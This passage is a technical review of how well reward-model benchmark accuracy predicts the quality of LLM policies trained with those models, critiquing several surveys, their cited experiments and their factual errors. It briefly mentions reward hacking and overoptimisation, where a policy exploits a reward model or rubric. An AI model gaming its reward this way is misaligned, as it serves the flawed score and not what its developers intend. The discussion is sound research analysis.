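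This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that testing on the policy's own responses gives no consistent advantage. The difference probably comes from the reward models. In the flipped-label experiment, they all learned from the same responses, so none had an advantage on the policy's writing, and almost any set of responses would show which had the noisiest labels. In the Pythia experiment, they had seen different amounts of the policy's writing, which a test on other responses can't detect. The second situation is more common in practice because developers often apply a public reward model to their own policy.

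Malik and colleagues found a mismatch between Llama-based reward models and a Tulu policy. It may have the same cause, although they didn't measure the reward models' accuracy on the policy's responses.

### Experiments from 2026

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test of alternatives to accuracy in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They trained each of four language models, with between 1 and 3.2 billion parameters, three times against each of 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM as the gold reward.

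Their theory separates reward model errors by their effect on training. An error is harmless if the reward model underrates a response that is not the best one, or misjudges a response that the policy almost never writes, because the policy gives that response little probability in both cases. Some errors help. Suppose the best response to a prompt has a true reward of 1 but the policy rarely writes it, a mediocre one has 0.8 and is much more common, and everything else has −1. A policy trained on these true rewards first learns to write the mediocre response almost every time, then stalls because it hardly samples the best one. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy learns the best response directly. The proof uses a simplified policy and a single prompt, and the team reproduced the effect in small simulations.

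The effect can also occur with rule-based rewards. The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow two formatting instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, a reward of 0.5 for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one, while a reward given only for following both could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, either reward tended to work. A reward that gives no credit for partial success may therefore sometimes produce a better policy.

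Shang and colleagues derive harm-aware accuracy from this theory. Ordinary accuracy counts a test item as passed if the reward model scores the better response above the worse ones. Harm-aware accuracy also counts it as passed if all the worse responses score below the policy's average for that prompt. If the policy's responses average 5, and the reward model gives the better test response 2 and the worse one 3, the item fails under ordinary accuracy but passes under harm-aware accuracy, because training would discourage both responses.

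Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the rise in true quality better than ordinary accuracy did. Using it to choose among the 13 reward models would also usually have lost less quality, relative to the best choice, than using ordinary accuracy. But its correlation with the rise in true quality remained below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. The team found similar trends when it measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, changed the gold reward, or had a GPT model judge the policies. A reward model that scores the policy's own responses higher than anything in the test set would also get perfect harm-aware accuracy, even if it couldn't tell the test responses apart.

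Generative reward models show the same gap between accuracy and usefulness. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained judges to compare short stories. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit votes, agreed with held-out votes 79 percent of the time. Smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, then learned from the gold judge's labels. Some gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size.

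The team then used the judges to train policies by online DPO, in which the policy writes new pairs of stories throughout training and the judge picks the better one. The gold judge rated the policies trained with verdict-only judges higher than those trained with judges that reasoned in seven of eight matched settings. Among the 4-billion-parameter judges that reasoned, training had raised accuracy from 60.0 to 83.2 percent. A policy trained with the 83.2 percent judge reached a peak rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when a policy trained with the 60.0 percent judge had a rating of 542. In a separate test, some judge checkpoints from partway through training also produced better policies than the final, more accurate judge.

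Two features of the experiment weaken the conclusion that reasoning makes a judge worse for training a policy. The judges with and without reasoning were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. The gold judge gives only a verdict, so it may share errors with the other judges that do the same. A limited check with a different judge was inconclusive. The drop in rating from 803 to 501 is stronger evidence because it happened within one training run, under the same gold judge.

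*R-Align* (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policies, each with a different generative reward model. The two reward models had comparable scores on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and PPE. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on general, science, code and instruction-following tests while the other collapsed. One comparison can't show how often this happens, but it shows that reward models with similar benchmark scores can produce very different policies.

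*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) changes the benchmark instead of the metric. It tests whether reward models can match individual preferences, and reports that its scores correlate significantly better with best-of-N and PPO results than those of other benchmarks. It also criticises earlier benchmarks for judging policies by indirect measures, such as question-answering tests or a language model without tailored criteria. The benchmark's developers ran this comparison themselves, so the result needs an independent test.

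The policies in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and hardly any of the evidence concerns policies that write long chains of thought. Raychev and colleagues used Qwen3 models that can reason at length but turned this ability off in the policies. A reward model for a policy that does reason at length would have to judge much longer responses, and it isn't known whether accuracy on ordinary benchmark responses predicts how well it would do this.

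### The case for accuracy

Measuring a reward model's accuracy takes far fewer resources than measuring policy quality. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-N but only 17 with PPO, and Frick and colleagues limited their study to nine because of the expense.

Accuracy also allows comparisons between reward models from different developers. Reward variance and harm-aware accuracy both depend on the policy, so they are more useful to a developer with a particular policy, but a public leaderboard would need a separate ranking for each policy. Measuring them takes little extra work, since the developer only has to sample some responses from the policy and score them, and can reuse the samples for every candidate reward model.

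Accuracy matters most in best-of-N. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there, because selection depends only on the ranking. The size of the gaps between scores makes no difference, as with Model 3. When accuracy is less than perfect, it still matters where the errors occur, as with Models 1 and 2.

Malik and colleagues call a good benchmark score a prerequisite for good results in reinforcement learning, but not a guarantee. Strictly, it isn't a prerequisite, because the theorem by Razin and colleagues covers an almost completely inaccurate reward model that trains a policy quickly. But someone has to construct that reward model with the right answer in mind. Among reward models that developers trained, low accuracy usually led to worse results. When the reward model and policy shared a lineage, the reward models that were least accurate on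 RewardBench 2 tended to produce the weakest policies. In the Pythia experiments, policies trained with more accurate reward models usually reached a given level of true quality with less drift from the starting policy.

Accuracy is therefore more useful for ruling out poor reward models than for choosing among good ones. For PPO, Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of the benchmark's top model rather than download the model itself. They recommend applying that recipe to a reward model that starts from the same language model as the policy.

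## Do the surveys connect accuracy to policy quality?

Some studies measure both a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policies that result from using it. So far, they suggest that accuracy is a good way to identify weak reward models but a poor way to choose between strong ones. This matters to anyone who picks a reward model or training method from a survey, because many of the scores that surveys cite are accuracies on fixed test sets.

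The table uses five questions to compare the four surveys that attempt a full classification. The survey by Zheng and colleagues has two rows because it changed between the October 2025 preprint and the version that ACL published in July 2026.

| Survey | Treats a better policy as the aim? | Cites linking studies? | Reports their numbers? | Runs its own test of the link? | Recommends by benchmark score alone? |
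|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in passing | No | No | Once, against implicit rewards |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Yes, six | For selection, not for training | Yes, for selection and search | Rarely |
| Zheng and colleagues, October 2025 | Yes | One, for another purpose | No | No | No |
| Zheng and colleagues, July 2026 | Yes | One, for another purpose | No | No | No, but it prints scores for 19 models |
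| Ji and colleagues, preprint | Yes, in general terms | No | No | No | No, it prints no scores |

On the first question, the surveys agree that a reward model should improve the policy trained with it. Even Ji and colleagues, who never discuss how to test a reward model, compare the reward to a prescription that has to make the patient better. The surveys differ in how much evidence they offer that a reward model that scores well on a test will improve the policy.

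### The one survey that tests the link

Liu and colleagues sort evaluations of reward models by how closely they resemble real use. Pairwise tests and correctness tests use fixed responses. A best-of-N score is the share of final answers that are right when the reward model picks from a policy's samples, and a search-guiding score is the share that are right when the reward model steers a search. They recommend evaluating process reward models (PRMs) on steps as well as outcomes, because a best-of-N score doesn't penalize flawed steps that lead to a right answer. They conclude that the common metrics, especially correctness tests, may not be enough to predict how a reward model performs in selection or in reinforcement learning.

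For selection, the survey cites Zhou and colleagues, who built the RMB benchmark. It reports Spearman correlations with best-of-N results of −0.4 to 0.4 for pairwise benchmarks such as RewardBench, and 0 to 0.7 for RMB. These ranges overlap considerably, so RMB is generally, but not always, the better guide. For PRMs, the survey gives a correlation of about 0.52 between ProcessBench and best-of-N, based on results from Zhang and colleagues at Qwen. It omits the much higher correlation of 0.87 that Malik and colleagues found for RewardBench 2. Even allowing for the wide range of models behind that figure, a reader of the survey alone would underestimate how well benchmarks predict best-of-N results.

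Their own experiment used six PRMs to guide two 7-billion-parameter policies, one from the Math-Shepherd project and one from Qwen, on 500 MATH problems. Each PRM guided each policy with best-of-N, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search, giving six comparisons per PRM. Results tended to improve with ProcessBench scores, but Skywork-PRM-7B, which ranked third on ProcessBench, ranked first in four of the six comparisons. The order of the PRMs also changed with the policy.

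The benchmark scores that Zheng and colleagues collected for the same six PRMs make the Skywork result less surprising.

| PRM | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 58.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 65.1 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 36.4 | 61.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 28.4 | 54.4 |

Skywork-PRM-7B ranks second on PRMBench, only 0.4 points behind the leader. If Liu and colleagues had plotted PRMBench scores instead, their main counterexample would have mostly disappeared. Their experiment is therefore better evidence against relying on ProcessBench than against accuracy tests in general. A PRM can be poor at finding the first wrong step and still rank whole solutions well.

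Six PRMs are also very few, since a Pearson correlation between six pairs of numbers has to exceed about 0.81 to differ significantly from zero at the 5 percent level. If all six PRMs were equally good and the six comparisons were independent, one of the PRMs would still come first in at least four comparisons about 5 percent of the time. The comparisons share problems and policies, so the real chance is higher. The result agrees with what larger studies found about outcome reward models, but by itself it is only suggestive.

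The experiment covers only selection and search. For reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues cite three linking studies in one sentence each and give no figures. They repeat the accuracy paradox of Chen and colleagues without mentioning how often the judges in that study were wrong. They also call the accuracies in these studies "correctness scores", although most of them are pairwise scores under the survey's own definitions. None of the three studies used a PRM. The survey is about reasoning, but these experiments were on chat and long-form question answering, and a reader can't tell this from the text.

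The surveys describe the PPE metrics from Frick and colleagues as relating well to actual RLHF performance, but this overstates the evidence, which comes from only nine policies.

### Where the same survey assumes the link

Liu and colleagues also compared how well language models solve problems with how well they judge solutions. The solving score averages results from two years of the AIME mathematics contest and a coding test. For the judging score, they prompted each model to act as an outcome reward model. OpenAI's o3 had a solving score of 85.4 percent and judged 86.9 percent of mathematics solutions correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.1 percent and 60.0 percent. Across the ten rows of results, the correlation between the solving average and the mathematics judging average is about 0.77.

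The team calls this a strong correlation with one exception, GPT-4o, which solved 18.0 percent of the problems but judged 75.3 percent correctly. GPT-4o judged more accurately than six models that solved more problems, including a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model that solved 60.6 percent. Among the four models that solved between 45 and 66 percent, judging scores were all between 71.0 and 73.7 and had no clear relation to solving ability.

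From this experiment the team predicts alternating progress, in which better reward models train better policies, which then make better reward models. The experiment gives some support to the second step, but the first assumes that a more accurate reward model trains a better policy, and the survey's next section casts doubt on that. The survey's conclusion has the same problem. It calls for more accurate PRMs to give more reliable signals in reinforcement learning, and for evaluation methods that better match real performance. Until developers have those methods, they can't know how much a more accurate PRM would help.

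The survey's section on generalisation describes an experiment that bears on this link, though Liu and colleagues don't use it for that purpose. Levine and colleagues found that a reward model was right on 72.3 percent of familiar pairs. Its accuracy fell to 70.3 percent when the prompts were translated into other languages, and to 65.7 percent when some words in the responses were replaced with random ones. Training a policy changes its responses, not the prompts, so the second drop is the one that matters in reinforcement learning. But training doesn't make a policy insert random words, so the experiment can't show how far accuracy would fall in practice.

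### A warning added between two versions

The October 2025 version of the survey by Zheng and colleagues does not discuss whether benchmark scores predict usefulness, though its conclusion calls for "standardized evaluation protocols". The ACL version adds an appendix section on what Zheng and colleagues call the proxy-reward gap, which they summarise as "Good Classifiers do not always make Good Navigators". They argue that a PRM with high accuracy on a fixed test may fail in tree search or reinforcement learning, because the policy then explores wrong paths unlike anything in the PRM's training data.

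The warning is right, but the section cites no measurement. It cites only the ProcessBench paper, as an example of a static benchmark, and rStar-Math, as an example of active search. The survey's bibliography doesn't include the papers by Frick, Wen, Chen, Razin or Malik and their colleagues. It does include the Qwen paper from which Liu and colleagues took their correlation of 0.52, but Zheng and colleagues cite that paper only for its method of filtering labels.

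The ACL version also adds the table of ProcessBench and PRMBench scores, which covers 16 PRMs and three general language models and gives scores to one decimal place. The new warning that such scores may not carry over to practical use comes a page later, and the paper doesn't connect it to the table. A column of best-of-N results would have let readers check this for the listed models.

Zheng and colleagues blame the gap mainly on poor calibration and poor robustness to unfamiliar text. When a calibrated PRM gives steps a score of 0.8, about 80 percent of them are correct. They want developers to put calibration first, but it would help some searches less than others. Suppose an overconfident PRM always reports a score halfway between the true probability and 1. A beam search that keeps the four partial solutions whose latest steps score highest would still keep the same four, because the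 order hasn't changed. A search that discards everything below 0.5 would discard nothing, because no score can fall below 0.5.

Multiplying the overconfident PRM's step scores can also rank partial solutions wrongly. Suppose the true chances of each step being correct are 0.90 and 0.40 in one two-step partial solution, and 0.60 and 0.62 in another. The second is slightly better, with a product of 0.37 against 0.36. The PRM would report 0.95 and 0.70 for the first and 0.80 and 0.81 for the second, giving products of 0.67 and 0.65, so the search would rank the first higher. Robustness therefore matters in every case, and calibration also matters when a developer uses cutoffs or products.

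The section also recommends testing PRMs on-policy, on text that the target policy writes. The experiments by Razin and colleagues support this more clearly than those by Wen and colleagues. The section further recommends continuing to update the reward model on the policy's latest errors. Zheng and colleagues present this as future work, but PRIME, which isn't in their bibliography, had already updated its PRM during training in 2025.

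They also want a PRM that can indicate when its scores are uncertain, so that a developer can call in a person or a tool. Liu and colleagues cite an encouraging result from Lou and colleagues, who gave a reward model multiplications of large random numbers, which its training data was unlikely to contain. Its scores varied far more than on familiar prompts. However, earlier work on language reward models found only a weak relation between uncertainty and error, so a developer would need to check that a PRM's uncertainty predicts its errors before relying on it.

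Both versions compare rule-based rewards, outcome reward models and PRMs on six qualities, such as cost, interpretability and resistance to hacking, but not on the quality of the policies they produce. The October version says that the higher cost of step labels "can often be justified" by the richer signal. The ACL version drops this remark and describes PRMs as far more costly, without saying what benefit the extra cost brings.

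### Mentions without measurements

Zhong and colleagues open their section on benchmarks by saying that errors in a reward model can damage the final policy. They cite three works for this, one of which is another survey, on AI safety. They then list three obstacles to evaluating reward models. The most direct test is to train a full policy, which is expensive. The result also depends on the policy, so it is hard to assess the reward model alone. And reward models are sensitive to style, subject and format, so a simple set of pairs isn't enough.

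The second obstacle, which deserves more attention than it gets, is that a policy can turn out badly because of the reward model, the strength of the drift penalty or the choice of starting policy. The mismatch between Llama-based reward models and a Tulu policy showed this. A fixed benchmark removes the last two influences. Zhong and colleagues treat dependence on the policy as a nuisance for evaluation, but later experimental studies report it as a finding, because a reward model that suits one policy may not suit another.

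They give PPE one sentence and report no correlations for it. They also give RMB one sentence, which mentions defects in earlier benchmarks but omits the correlations with best-of-N that Liu and colleagues report from the RMB paper.

In their passage on training, Zhong and colleagues describe overoptimisation as tuning a reward model too closely to a narrow measure, such as accuracy on one static benchmark, and add that a policy trained against such a model may exploit it. The term normally describes the policy, which can overoptimise against a reward model that nobody has tuned to a benchmark, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Still, the passage is the closest Zhong and colleagues come to saying that a high benchmark score can mislead. They cite the paper by Wen and colleagues there, again without any of its results.

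In one place they do rank methods by benchmark accuracy, citing RewardBench for the claim that implicit rewards generally do worse than explicit reward models. RM-Bench, which they describe elsewhere, gave the opposite order. The claim may still be correct, given the policies that Lin and colleagues trained, but RewardBench alone doesn't establish it.

Zhong and colleagues end their survey by asking whether rule-based rewards are enough, whether mixtures of experts beat the Bradley-Terry model, and how to prevent reward hacking once language models surpass the best human experts. None of these three open questions is about evaluation, but a developer can't answer the second without deciding whether "beat" means higher accuracy or a better resulting policy.

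Ji and colleagues recommend methods without giving any scores. They describe a shift from reinforcement learning to DPO and to examples in prompts, and say that these methods are more stable, efficient and scalable, but they don't compare the quality of the policies. They cite Coste and colleagues to explain that combining reward models reduces overfitting, but don't say how much better the resulting policies were.

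*A Comprehensive Survey on Learning from Rewards for Large Language Models* (Wu, 2025) covers the subject more broadly. According to the abstract, learning from rewards gives language models "aligned preferences and deep reasoning capabilities". The abstract lists benchmarks for reward models as a separate topic but doesn't address whether they predict those capabilities. The August 2026 survey of rubrics does raise the question of how a trained policy exploits a rubric, but testing whether a judge agrees with people on fixed responses can't answer it.

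### Errors of fact

Some mistakes in the surveys would change what a reader does. The most serious one is about Math-Shepherd. Zhong and colleagues correctly describe its labels as estimates from sampled completions, but Zheng and colleagues attribute them to symbolic tools in both versions of their survey. Their ACL appendix then cites Math-Shepherd as an example of automated supervision that risks an "echo chamber", in which a reward model and a policy share the same blind spots. That worry makes sense for labels that depend on a language model's completions, but much less for labels from symbolic tools.

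The ACL version's argument that step scores are easy to exploit relies on a doubtful comparison of the standard deviations of length in PRM800K, which are 71.7 tokens for steps and 50.6 for whole solutions. The dataset has roughly eleven labelled steps per solution, so if step lengths varied independently, the standard deviation for whole solutions would be about 235 tokens. It could be as low as 50.6 only if solutions with long steps almost always had short ones to balance them.

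The 50.6 more likely refers to each solution's average step length. It would then be lower than 71.7 simply because averages vary less than the values they average. Under either reading, the numbers measure the length of the text, not the reward a PRM gives it, so they are no evidence that PRMs are easier to exploit. The October version doesn't contain the argument.

Zhong and colleagues incorrectly state that PPE evaluates reward models "by launching an end-to-end RLHF experiment". Frick and colleagues trained policies once to validate the benchmark, but running PPE on a new reward model requires no training. The error might lead readers to avoid PPE because they think it requires the training it was designed to eliminate.

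They also describe the PRM of Uesato and colleagues as evaluating each step individually, but its labels cover all the steps so far. A developer relying on this description could choose the wrong rule for combining the PRM's scores.

Ji and colleagues list InstructGPT among systems whose rewards combine safety classifiers, factuality checkers, toxicity detectors and diversity metrics, but InstructGPT's reward model gave a single score learned from rankings. They also credit Cobbe and colleagues with combining step and outcome rewards. If this refers to the GSM8K paper, it is also wrong, because that paper's verifier learned only from final answers.

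Other errors mainly waste the reader's time. Zheng and colleagues wrongly credit ThinkPRM to two papers, one by Lee and colleagues on reward models across several domains and one by Snell and colleagues on test-time computation, which is a year older than ThinkPRM. They also cite a paper on self-rewarding language models for ReasonRAG, a method for agents that retrieve documents, although the correct paper is the next entry in their bibliography.

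Both of these mistakes were already in the October version and remained after revision and peer review. The October version also described a model called BiRM but cited the paper on BiPRM, and the ACL version corrects this by separating the two. The errors in Liu and colleagues' preprint, such as the mislabelled MMLU row, are less serious.

### In defence of the surveys

A survey should first tell readers which methods exist and how they relate, and the surveys do this reasonably well. Zhong and colleagues wrote for beginners, who need to know what a reward model is before they can consider whether its accuracy is meaningful. Surveys aren't expected to train policies, and Liu and colleagues did more than usual by running any experiments at all.

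The surveys' timing also excuses much of this. When Zhong and colleagues released their survey in April 2025, the main existing studies linking accuracy to policy quality were only months old. The papers by Razin and colleagues and by Malik and colleagues date from the same year, and the experiments of Shang, Raychev and their colleagues came in 2026, after every survey in the table except the ACL version. The early results were mixed too, and a cautious reviewer might prefer to wait.

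This defence has limits, because Zhong and colleagues already cite Frick and colleagues three times in a few paragraphs and could have added the main correlation in a clause. It is weakest for the ACL version, whose bibliography includes papers from 2026 and whose appendix raises the issue directly.

Zheng and colleagues were reviewing PRMs, and the studies they left out that link accuracy to policy quality deal almost entirely with reward models that score whole responses. This is a reasonable defence of the omission for reinforcement learning, because none of those studies trained policies against a series of PRMs of different accuracy, so there was no correlation to quote. It doesn't hold for selection and search, because Liu and colleagues had published their experiment with six PRMs nine months earlier.
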